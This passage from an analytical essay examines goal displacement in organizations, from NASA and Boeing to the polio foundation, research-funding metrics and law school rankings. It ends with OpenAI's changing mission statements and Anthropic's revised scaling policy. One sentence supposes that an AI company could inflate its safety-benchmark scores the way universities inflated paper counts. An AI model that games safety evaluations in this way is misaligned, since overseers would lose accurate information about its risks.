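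This accident is weaker evidence of goal displacement than the MAX crashes. Factory workers were under pressure to keep production moving, but investigators did not find that anyone had left out the bolts to save time. Decoupling describes it better, since Boeing had a suitable procedure that workers often did not follow. But the company had known about such failures for years and kept building airplanes while its attempts to correct them fell short.

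After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 of these airplanes a month. In September 2025 it allowed the company to resume some of the final safety certifications that the agency had taken over, and in October it raised the limit to 42. These decisions show that the FAA was satisfied with Boeing's progress, but it had also been satisfied with the company before the crashes.

### How much schedule and cost explain

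Investigators know which warning mattered, which the people they judge did not know at the time. L. Michael Weeks, who approved the 1983 waiver for the O-rings at NASA headquarters, told the Rogers Commission that the boosters had seemed among the least worrisome parts of the shuttle. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's staff received so much information that they struggled to identify what was important. Hindsight can therefore make the managers look more careless than they were, but it does not explain away the written objections to the booster joint, which began in 1977, or the Boeing pilot's simulator test six years before the first crash.

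Technical misjudgment is a stronger rival explanation. NASA and Thiokol did not fully understand how the joint sealed, and Boeing misjudged how quickly pilots would react to a failure. But the most important errors all allowed the organization to keep to its plans, whereas ignorance alone should sometimes make people too cautious. Accident reports probably exaggerate how one-sided the errors were, because unnecessary delays do not cause disasters and no commission investigates them.

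Weak regulation helps explain why nobody stopped these decisions. NASA largely regulated itself, and the FAA depended on Boeing's employees. But Boeing's reason for choosing a dangerous design came from its sales agreement with Southwest, not from weak regulation.

Proving that a financial goal caused a particular decision is much harder. Weeks signed the O-ring waiver less than a week before a shuttle launch in April 1983. Two other NASA officials said the agency had approved it so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection. The timing supports the two officials' account but does not establish Weeks's motive. In 2021 prosecutors charged one of Boeing's senior pilots with deceiving the FAA about MCAS to save the company money, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's documents show that the goal of avoiding simulator training affected how the company described MCAS.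 They are less clear about why Boeing's engineers relied on a single sensor, and the engineers may simply have considered that design safe enough.

Investigators can establish what proof an organization required before it would delay more easily than they can establish its managers' motives. Thiokol's engineers had to show that the seals would fail, and Columbia's engineers had to justify the photographs that might have shown the damage. At Boeing, an engineer who wanted a change that might require simulator training had to overcome a financial commitment to avoid that training. These engineers could lose the argument even if no superior was willing to trade lives for money.

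## Whether a changed goal is a failure or a sensible adaptation

Neither NASA nor Boeing ever announced that schedules or training costs had taken priority over safety. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, by contrast, announced at a press conference in July 1958 that it was moving beyond polio. Some sociologists thought their colleagues were too quick to call such changes "displacement". They argued that goals change because circumstances do, and that the new goal may be better than the old one.

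### How the polio foundation chose a new aim

President Franklin Roosevelt created the foundation in 1938 and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. It raised most of its money in small gifts, paid for patients' care and funded research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, report that in 1951 O'Connor was already worrying about success, four years before Salk's vaccine proved effective. He compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete.

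O'Connor hired Melvin Glasser to plan for the day when polio was beaten. In 1954 the Gallup organization surveyed 2,000 Americans for the foundation, and Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. David Sills drew on the Columbia research for his 1957 book about the foundation, *The Volunteers*. He predicted that the foundation would adapt successfully because its volunteers had already made it broader than a single-purpose organization. In *Voluntary Associations*, a 1968 encyclopedia article, he reported that events had proved him right, since the foundation was still successful and now worked on birth defects.

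Peter Blau had described the same process in 1955. When officials in the two government agencies he studied had met an objective, they often looked for new and wider ones instead of clinging to their procedures. He called this the "succession of goals". Blau thought that success creates pressure to find new goals, because an organization has to motivate its members and justify its existence. Sills used Blau's finding to answer the pessimism of Michels and Selznick. But Michels blamed the conservatism of socialist parties on the same wish to justify an organization's existence, so we cannot use this motive to tell a sensible change from a bad one.

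The foundation had mixed motives for choosing birth defects. One of Glasser's 28 criteria for a new program called for a health problem that threatened people in every region and social class, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts from everyone. Glasser considered the diseases of old age a huge public concern, but the foundation's leaders rejected them, partly because O'Connor thought they would not interest the local chapters. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, quotes a 1954 letter in which Glasser told O'Connor that contributions often depended on "fantasy hope", so a new program had to promise an eventual cure, however distant. A skeptic could conclude that the foundation picked a disease to suit its fundraising, but Glasser also looked for problems that other national agencies neglected, and the leaders wanted one where the foundation's experience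 with viruses and childhood disease would help.

The change nearly ruined the foundation. Donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and then fell for ten years. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. In a January 1960 newspaper column, Eleanor Roosevelt wrote that these patients would need care for a long time and that the March of Dimes would pay for it (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960). O'Connor had made a similar pledge, but he ended the patient aid program that year.

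### The YMCA and three other associations

The YMCA changed more gradually. Evangelical Protestants founded it in London in 1844 to improve the spiritual lives of young working men. In a 1963 study, Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton traced how the American YMCA moved from evangelism toward general services such as athletics. Between 1860 and about 1900, many local associations argued over evangelism and physical training, while formal religious programs declined.

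Zald and Denton attributed the YMCA's flexibility to how it was organized. Its members paid fees, so it had to offer things they would pay for. It was a federation, which left local associations room to differ. The secretaries who ran them had no strong ideology of their own and depended on local boards. The official purpose of developing character was broad enough to justify both swimming classes and prayer meetings.

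Sills compared four associations whose circumstances had changed. He classed the YMCA and the American Red Cross as successful, and the Townsend movement and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union as unsuccessful. The temperance union had not shrunk, but it kept condemning alcohol after middle-class Americans had come to accept drinking. Sills seems to have judged success largely by growth and influence, so an association that gave up its cause to attract members could do well by his standard. A temperance campaigner could reply that the union had at least stayed loyal to its cause.

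An organization's reasons for adopting a new aim do not determine whether the aim is worthwhile. After the world wars, the Red Cross had a structure and finances too large for disaster relief alone, so it took on public health work and a blood donor program. It was looking for work to match its size, as a critic of self-serving bureaucracies would expect, but the program also supplied blood that hospitals needed.

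### Whether organizations have goals at all

Blau and Sills assumed that an organization has a goal, which can change, but other theorists doubted this. Herbert Simon argued in 1964 that organizational decisions rarely aim at a single goal and usually have to satisfy a set of constraints. A company that mixes animal feed, for example, can look for the cheapest mix that meets a nutritional standard or the most nutritious mix within a budget. Cost looks like the goal in the first case and a constraint in the second, but the company may end up with the same mix, so which requirement an observer calls the goal is partly arbitrary.

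Simon's view changes what a claim of displacement means, but researchers can still test such a claim. NASA's managers had to meet both a schedule and a safety standard. Someone who follows Simon could ask which requirement the managers relaxed when they could not meet both, instead of saying that the schedule replaced safety as the goal. Researchers can answer that question from the record of O-ring waivers, without a theory of what NASA really wanted.

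Richard Cyert and James March (1963) described a business as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others with conflicting demands. Its goals come from bargaining among these groups, which never fully settle their differences. The company often attends to one demand at a time, for example by pleasing customers this quarter and steadying production the next. In good years, spare resources let it satisfy demands that would otherwise conflict, but the conflicts return when money is short. On this account, an apparent change of goal may only mean that one member of the coalition has gained bargaining power.

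*The Concept of Organizational Goal* replied that Cyert and March expected too much of a shared goal. They denied that a coalition agrees on its goals, since its members rarely rank them in the same order. But even one person may hold several values without being able to rank them. The members of a group can likewise agree on several goals while disagreeing about which matters most.

In 1973, Petro Georgiou rejected the idea that organizations have goals. He described an organization as a marketplace in which people exchange incentives for their own purposes. A hospital, for example, gives doctors income and reputation, donors prestige, and patients treatment, and it survives as long as enough people find the exchange worthwhile. If Georgiou is right, an organization has no original goal to displace.

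This may describe people's motives accurately, but it overlooks that an official goal can matter as a commitment even when it explains little of what people do. A charity asks for money for a stated purpose, and the law can hold its trustees to that purpose even if none of them personally cares about it. Donors who gave dimes for polio patients had a claim on the foundation that did not depend on what O'Connor or the volunteers wanted.

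March also argued in a 1971 essay that people often learn what they want by acting, so they should sometimes treat their goals as hypotheses. With Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen, he applied a similar idea to universities in 1972. The polio foundation's history partly fits this view. In 1958 O'Connor announced a program covering polio, other viral diseases, arthritis, birth defects and disorders of the nervous system, and called the foundation a "flexible force". Over the next several years its leaders found that they could rally supporters around birth defects, and they dropped arthritis from the program.

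Karl Weick noted that organizations frequently invent goals to suit what they have already done, as Gaertner and Ramnarayan report in *Organizational Effectiveness*. An organization that has invented an excuse can give the same account afterwards as one that has found a better aim. Outsiders can tell them apart only if someone wrote down beforehand what the organization was trying to do and what result would count as failure.

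### The cost of calling every change an adaptation

Gaertner and Ramnarayan define an effective organization as one that can account for its work in ways the people it answers to will accept. Their example is a U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program that gave towns grants to build sewage treatment plants. Critics within the agency complained that the program concentrated on getting contract money out and paid too little attention to whether towns spent it well. The program then changed which outputs it counted in its productivity index and how it weighted them. The new formula showed a 12 percent rise in productivity, while the old one would have shown a fall of about 30 percent.

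The program's work had shifted, and finished plants are closer to the aim of clean water than contracts are. Gaertner and Ramnarayan do not accuse the program of changing the formula to look better. But an organization that changes its aim and its measure at the same time can hide a decline from outsiders and perhaps from itself. The EPA could have reduced this risk by publishing both figures for a few years.

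The theorists' arguments also disadvantage the people an organization was meant to serve. If its goal is whatever it now does, it can never fail, and nobody can object that it has abandoned them. A polio patient who lost her aid in 1960 had grounds to complain only because the foundation had committed to paying for her care.

Almost any change can look like continuity if the goal is described generally enough. In Associations Now (2020), Rahul Gupta, then the March of Dimes' chief medical officer, compared premature birth to polio because both cause death and long-term disability. The comparison is accurate, but car accidents also kill and disable people, so it does little to limit what the organization could take on next.

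In a 2005 study, Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey examined the effects of vague goals in American federal agencies. Their measures of ambiguity included how much room an agency's legal mandate left for interpretation, how many goals the agency listed without clear priorities, and whether its performance indicators recorded objective results or only workload and subjective judgments. Agencies with more ambiguous goals generally got lower ratings from their employees on things such as productivity and work quality.

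These findings are correlations, and agencies with difficult tasks may have both vaguer goals and poorer results. Employees may also rate an agency highly because clear goals make their jobs more pleasant. The measure based on indicators is still useful for studying displacement, because workload counts can easily replace results.

Vague goals helped the YMCA follow its members' interests but hurt the polio foundation. The public, which had understood a campaign against polio, did not understand a "flexible force". In 1965, when the foundation concentrated on birth defects, donations rose for the first time in a decade. Baghdady and Maddock credit the narrower mission, along with better public education and training for volunteers. But Dron describes how news about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, made the public intensely interested in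 birth defects from 1962. Without that publicity, the foundation might have recovered more slowly, even with a clear mission.

### Four questions about a changed goal

The dispute suggests four questions for judging whether a change of goal is a failure.

**Was the change openly decided?** An open decision gives people a chance to object and leaves a record of the reasons, which others can check later. The decision can still be bad, since a board can publicly vote to abandon the people who depend on the organization.

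Whether a new aim serves the same beneficiaries depends on how broadly one describes them. The polio foundation served children before and after 1958, but not the same children. People who are expensive or difficult to help are the most likely to lose from a change, so a good test is to ask what happened to them.

**Was the old aim reached, or could the organization still reach it?** Leaders who prefer a new aim are poor judges of whether the old one can still be reached. Evidence they do not control, such as a vaccine trial or a court ruling, is more convincing. An organization that reaches its aim does not have to find another. The Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, two groups that opposed British rule in colonial America, dissolved once they had achieved their purpose. In Nonprofit Quarterly, the president of an American advocacy organization argues that deliberately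 closing can be the most responsible choice, because others can then carry the work forward.

**Can the organization reverse the change?** A reversible change needs less justification because a mistake does less harm. Hudson (1978), in *Maintaining Goals in a Mutual-Benefit Association*, describes an association that tried to hand each of its programs to another organization. It succeeded often enough that no program became entrenched and no single group could dominate.

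Applied to the polio foundation, the American workshops for the blind and the YMCA, the questions give different results.

| Question | Polio foundation | Workshops for the blind | YMCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly decided? | Yes, with a public announcement | No, it grew out of managers' choices of workers | Partly, through decades of local argument |
| Same beneficiaries? | Children still, but not polio patients | Not the slower workers | A wider group, with less religious teaching |
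| Old aim reached or reachable? | Prevention largely reached, care still needed | Still reachable for some | Not reached, and people disagree about what it was |
| Reversible? | Partly, since it later gave up arthritis | Yes, at a cost in output | With difficulty, because of its buildings and paying members |

The polio foundation's move into birth defects was a sensible adaptation as far as prevention goes. A vaccine existed, the foundation announced its plans, and it had skills it could use in the new work. Its treatment of polio patients is harder to defend. The chapters could not pay their bills, but in the year O'Connor ended patient aid, he also told them to send 25 percent of their net campaign income to a central research fund. According to Dron, the foundation had spent only 7 to 11 percent on polio research over the previous two decades. The percentages may not have quite the same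 base, but the difference suggests that ending the aid was partly a choice between patients and research. The foundation's staff also knew that for years they would have to refuse care to most children with birth defects, including many of the most severely disabled.

The workshops' change of goal was a failure for blind people who were old or had a second disability, and no one had openly decided that they mattered less. It is unclear how many of the best workers could have found outside jobs, but this matters only when judging the effect on the people the workshops kept. Those they turned away lost their chance of training and work, regardless of what private employers were willing to do.

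It is unclear whether the YMCA failed or adapted, because its original aim can be read in two ways. In a 1957 editorial on whether the YMCA would recover its gospel, Christianity Today maintained that social reform had been a by-product of the effort to win souls. If the aim was conversion, the gymnasium displaced it, and the paying members who came for the gymnasium made the change hard to reverse. But Sills gives the association's initial goal as improving the "spiritual, mental, and social condition of young men". A secretary who opened a swimming pool and a reading room could fairly claim to be working toward two parts of that goal. The YMCA also later admitted boys, women and non-Protestants, who gained something the founders had not offered them.

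## Research organizations judged by publications and rankings

The polio foundation learned from a large field trial in 1955 that its vaccine worked. Research organizations seldom get such a clear answer. A laboratory may not find out for twenty years whether a line of work mattered. A failed experiment is also hard to interpret, because ruling out a promising drug can save other laboratories years of work. Usually only specialists in the same field can tell whether the experiment was any good.

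Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, points out that specialists have little time to spare because they already review articles, assess grant applications and sit on appointment committees, so governments have turned to numerical measures, which are cheaper. *The Impact on Research Quality of Performance Based Funding* (2018), a study of New Zealand's system, cites a warning that the delay between publication and citation makes citation counts an unreliable measure of academics' output. Papers are easier to count than citations because they are available as soon as a journal prints them.

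If research organizations respond to measures as the employment office did, we would expect a university paid per paper to produce more papers, especially those that take the least effort, and to judge its departments by the same count. A university that depends on a ranking to attract students would spend more on whatever the ranking counts. A funder that has to show results every few years would prefer predictable projects, and the institutes it pays would stop proposing risky ones.

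### Australia's payments for publications

In the early 1990s the Australian government began using a formula to distribute the research portion of its grants to universities. In 1995 it added publication counts to the formula. A university received the same amount for every peer-reviewed journal article, regardless of the article's quality. In *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, Butler (2003) calculates that this amount rose from A$761 in 1996 to A$3,307 in 2002, when a book was worth five times as much. Butler reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, whose publications had earned it.

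To see how universities responded, Butler divided the journals in a large citation database into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She then compared Australian universities' share of the world's papers in 1989–93 and 1996–2000.

| Journals, by citation rate | Growth in Australian universities' share |
|---|---|
| Top quarter | 28% |
| Second quarter | 15% |
| Third quarter | 55% |
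| Bottom quarter | 100% |

Butler considered other explanations. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO, none of which the formula covered, showed no similar change. The cause was therefore probably specific to universities, and the formula is the obvious candidate.

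Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia was publishing more but had fallen from sixth to tenth in citation impact among 11 developed countries between 1988 and 1993. She blamed a culture of evaluation that rewarded publication counts and gave little weight to quality.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output based research funding*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and concluded that Australian research had improved in quality as well as quantity. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, asked how the two sides had reached such different conclusions.

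The formula could not have caused the original fall in Australia's rank, although it may have slowed the recovery. The rank fell between 1988 and 1993, before publication counts entered the formula, and universities only began reporting their publications in 1993. LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science*, a summary of a book by Butler, dates the decline to the second half of the 1980s and reports that citations then grew in line with publications.

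The two sides could also disagree because the amount of good work can rise while average quality falls. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each of the four groups of journals, and each group then grows at the rate in the table. The country's total rises from 400 papers to 598. Its papers in the top group rise from 100 to 128, but their share of its output falls from 25 to 21 percent. This cannot settle the whole dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues claim that quality itself rose.

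The Australian data support the prediction that paying for papers produces more papers, with the largest increase in less-cited journals. But they do not show that Australian research got worse, which would be necessary to establish goal displacement.

One possible remedy is to pay for quality. From 1989 Spain gave researchers bonuses for articles in prestigious journals, and Butler reports that Spanish output in indexed journals rose well above its long-term trend, as the government had intended. Norway's funding formula also took quality into account. It is uncertain whether this formula worked better than Australia's, because *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the evidence in a comparison favoring Norway's contradicts the comparison's conclusions.

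### Italy's citation thresholds

A 2010 Italian law required candidates for senior university posts to pass a national accreditation. One purpose was to keep out mediocre candidates, according to *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021). In the sciences, candidates generally had to pass the threshold on two of three measures, which were their number of articles, their citations and their h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each. The agency in charge counted self-citations, so researchers could raise their citations and h-index by citing themselves.

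Colleagues can also agree to cite each other, which a count of self-citations would miss. Therefore, in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) measured "inwardness", the percentage of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with an author in the same country. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 300 of them come from papers with an author in Italy, Italy's inwardness is 30 percent.

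Between 2000 and 2008, inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points in Italy and 1.7 in Germany. Over the next eight years it rose by 8.3 points in Italy and by 5.5 in Germany, which had the second-largest increase among the G10 countries. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields. More international collaboration can raise inwardness, because a paper by French and Italian authors counts as domestic for both countries, but Italy's collaboration did not grow unusually fast. Baccini and colleagues could not directly rule out that Italian researchers had turned to narrower, more national topics, but they thought it unlikely that this had happened in so many fields at once.

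Italy's inwardness began to rise faster shortly before the new rules came into force. Baccini and colleagues explain that a researcher writing in 2012 cites papers from earlier years, so a new citation habit also changes the figures for those years. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the timing weaker evidence about the cause. *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) rejected the finding and credited the evaluations with increasing the impact of Italian research.

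The 2019 method was also flawed because it counted citations up to 2016, which gave papers from 2000 seventeen years to collect them and papers from 2016 only one. Self-citations tend to arrive early, so this inflated the domestic share of citations for recent papers. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, gave every year's papers the same amount of time. With this correction, the domestic share fell over time in most of the 50 countries they studied. Italy was still the only G10 country with an unusual trend.

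Eleven other countries had unusual trends, and all had introduced rewards for publications or citations. Baccini and Petrovich looked into these policies after identifying the countries, which made it easier to find a policy that seemed to fit. Their comparison with Belgium, Croatia and Sweden is more informative, because these countries use citations to evaluate universities but show no unusual trend. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that citation measures change behavior most when they directly affect who gets a post or a raise, and less when they are one part of a university's funding formula. They acknowledge that they have not proved the cause.

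Abramo and colleagues studied more than 15,000 Italian professors and found that self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5 percent after the accreditation began. The rise occurred in every discipline and rank, with very few extreme cases. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since authors who know that citations count may credit their own earlier work more carefully. None of these studies tested whether Italy appointed better or worse professors as a result.

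### How law schools responded to rankings

The magazine U.S. News & World Report publishes an influential ranking of American law schools. In a 2007 study based largely on interviews, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used the ranking to examine reactivity, people's tendency to change their behavior because someone is measuring it.

Espeland and Sauder described two ways that rankings affect law schools. First, a ranking can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because part of each school's score came from a survey of its reputation among academics and lawyers, who might know little about a school except its previous rank. Second, a ranking turns differences in kind into differences in amount, which they call commensuration. A school that trains lawyers for poor rural counties and one that trains them for corporate firms might be ranked 120th and 30th on the same list.

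Schools moved money toward what the ranking counted, for example by giving scholarships to applicants with high test scores instead of those who most needed help. Some also gamed the ranking. For years U.S. News counted only full-time students' test scores, so a school could raise its average by admitting weaker applicants to its part-time program.

A later study by Sauder and Espeland found that some schools set or redefined their goals in terms of the rankings, according to the Spokane Journal's *Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds*. Schools that aimed to promote public service or serve disadvantaged students had to compromise that mission or lose their standing as good law schools. Setting goals this way may be surrogation, but a dean who announces a target rank could also be telling donors and applicants what they want to hear. Interviews are good evidence of how rankings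 affect decisions, but they cannot show how much a school would have changed without the rankings. Deans may also blame the rankings for unpopular choices they wanted to make anyway.

In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop supplying data for the U.S. News rankings, and dozens of other schools followed. Yale's dean objected that the rankings penalized schools for funding graduates to work in public interest jobs. U.S. News then gave those jobs full credit and reduced the weight of its reputation survey. Refusing to cooperate is much riskier for a school ranked 90th than for Yale, which would attract excellent applicants at any rank.

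Some universities have tried to improve their rank by changing who counts as their researchers. Baccini and Petrovich mention that Saudi universities have been criticized for affiliating highly cited scientists from elsewhere. In 2025 Lokman Meho, an information scientist, examined 18 universities in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their output had risen sharply, while their researchers had become less likely to be the first or corresponding author. Meho chose the universities because of this pattern, so his study does not show how common it is.

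### Grants that tolerate failure

In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, appointed scientists for five years and usually renewed them at least once. Scientists could change direction if an idea failed, and those HHMI dropped received two more years of reduced support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, usually funded a specified project for three to five years and was less forgiving when the scientist applied for renewal.

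HHMI chose outstanding scientists who would probably have done well anyway, so the economists compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled those HHMI had chosen. They compared how much each group's work changed after the time of appointment.

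Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) support increased scientists' output by an estimated 39 percent, and their output of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators were also 35 percent more likely to publish papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. If HHMI had only picked scientists who were already improving, their failures should not have become more common. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers suggests that they took greater risks.

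The weighting could not account for promise that HHMI's reviewers saw but that was not visible in the scientists' records. HHMI also provided generous funding and prestige, which may have attracted better students and more citations. The study is therefore stronger evidence for HHMI's whole approach than for tolerance of failure alone. Its results come from an elite group, and a mediocre laboratory might use the same freedom to do very little. HHMI limited that risk by having experts review its scientists and by dropping some of them.

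### Whether assessment reform is working

More than 700 organizations have signed the 2022 agreement to reform research assessment that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment. The signatories promise to rely mainly on expert judgment and to avoid using university rankings to assess researchers. Signing is easy, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that practice has changed.

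A study published in Nature in 2025 examined 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies around the world. Quantitative measures remained popular, although preferences differed between countries. Some of the policies predate the agreement, so the study is more useful as a baseline than as a test of the reforms. It also covers what the policies require, which may differ from what committees do.

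Britain's research funders have had difficulty measuring a broader aim, research culture and environment. They planned to base a quarter of each university's score in the 2029 national assessment on it. In September 2025 they paused the design work amid criticism. That December they renamed this part, cut its weight to 20 percent and increased the weight of research outputs. Culture may well matter to good research, but universities asked to prove that theirs is healthy could respond with more policies and staff surveys.

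Two French institutions have gone further than signing an agreement. Sorbonne University announced in 2025 that it would leave the Times Higher Education ranking, although it could lose foreign applicants as a result. The national research center CNRS gave up its access to Web of Science, a major citation database, at the start of 2026. CNRS also saves the subscription fee, so its decision is weaker evidence of its priorities than Sorbonne's is.

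These changes are too recent to tell whether research has improved. Researchers could test this by comparing universities that dropped publication counts at different times. They could measure outcomes that neither the old system nor the new one rewards, such as whether other laboratories can repeat a university's experiments.

### Which findings apply outside academic publishing

Citation clubs and the move into less-cited journals depend on academic publishing, because a laboratory that keeps its results private has no citations to trade. The law schools' experience applies only where outsiders compare organizations on a public scale and act on the result.

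The Australian finding about quantity should apply more widely, because the effect requires only a count that ignores quality and a reward for raising it. A laboratory could raise its number of internal reports or completed tests in the same way, and an AI company could raise its scores on safety benchmarks. Managers can also pass such a target down to each team, as Australian universities did with their departments.

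The grant comparison probably applies to private laboratories too, though the size of the effect is less certain. A laboratory studying whether a chemical is safe needs staff who will report that a promising test does not work. If its funder treats that report as a failure, the staff have a reason to choose questions with more predictable answers. But HHMI relied on outside experts who could read its scientists' papers, and a private laboratory would have to give reviewers similar access.

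Private laboratories are also harder to study. Butler's critics could check her claims because databases record where Australian scientists publish, and Baccini and Petrovich could correct the earlier Italian figures for the same reason. In a laboratory that publishes little, the only people with the data to test a measure may be the managers whose success depends on it.

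## AI companies' missions and safety commitments under commercial pressure

AI companies run private laboratories of this kind, and success at their missions is even harder to measure than the quality of research. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, aims to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, a system that can do most of the work people do. Former OpenAI employees founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and wants to show that a company can build AI safely.

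Benefiting humanity is an intangible goal. A new model might help chemists find a drug, put some translators out of work, and make it slightly easier to build a biological weapon. People will disagree about how to weigh the drug against the jobs, and the added danger may stay invisible until someone builds the weapon. The benefit also depends on what would have happened without the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the founders' aim as reducing the overall risk from AI compared with a world without Anthropic, but nobody can observe that world. An AI company can, however, count its revenue and users every day, and benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank a new model against its rivals soon after its release.

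Commercial success is also a means to the mission. Training advanced models is expensive, and Amodei argues that a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads the field. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. If leading serves the mission, managers can defend almost any decision that keeps the company in the lead, much as Michels's party officials could defend almost anything that kept the party intact.

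### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax filing, which the Internal Revenue Service can use to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
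| 2016 | Benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the passage about sharing plans and working with a larger community |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
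| 2024 | Cut to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

All of OpenAI's filings for years before 2024 mentioned safe AI, but only those for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely". The 2024 filing, which became public in November 2025, no longer mentioned safety or claimed that OpenAI did not need to make money.

That claim had been doubtful for years. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, writes that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and promised Microsoft a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024 investors provided another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company. OpenAI settled the terms of that change with California's and Delaware's attorneys general in October 2025. The nonprofit, now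 the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of a new company, the OpenAI Group, and Microsoft owns 27 percent. The Group is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the interests of both society and shareholders but can decide how to weigh them.

Ebrahim takes the new mission statement as an explicit signal that OpenAI prioritizes profits over the safety of its products. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company's position that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website.

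OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from its mission statement is weaker evidence of goal displacement than it looks. The company's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, had already described the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 filing, so OpenAI did not adopt a new aim when it restructured. But the charter also contains specific promises about safety that the filing lacks.

The Foundation still appoints the Group's entire board, and one of the Foundation's committees can halt a release it considers too risky. The Group's board must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Ebrahim also argues that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses ownership with control. His more serious objection is that all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so they would be overseeing themselves. California regulators had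 demanded more in 1992, when the nonprofit health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company. They required it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate foundation, which gained majority control.

The strongest case for goal displacement at OpenAI concerns money. Investors the company needed made their support conditional on a new structure, and the promise of independence from financial returns disappeared. That promise was arguably decoupled from practice between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI closed the gap by changing the promise. The restructuring also resembles an open adaptation in some ways, since the company announced it and public officials negotiated the terms. The safety provisions could still be decoupled from practice if the committee has the power to stop a release but never uses it when the company objects.

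### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time". In the announcement, Anthropic explained that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

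Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 without this pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the old and new policies. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It had also committed to protecting more capable models from theft by hostile governments, but this is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

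Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

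Much of this reasoning is based on competition. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument may well be correct, but it resembles the tenants' association's reason for not suing the city, and a company could use it whenever a safeguard became expensive.

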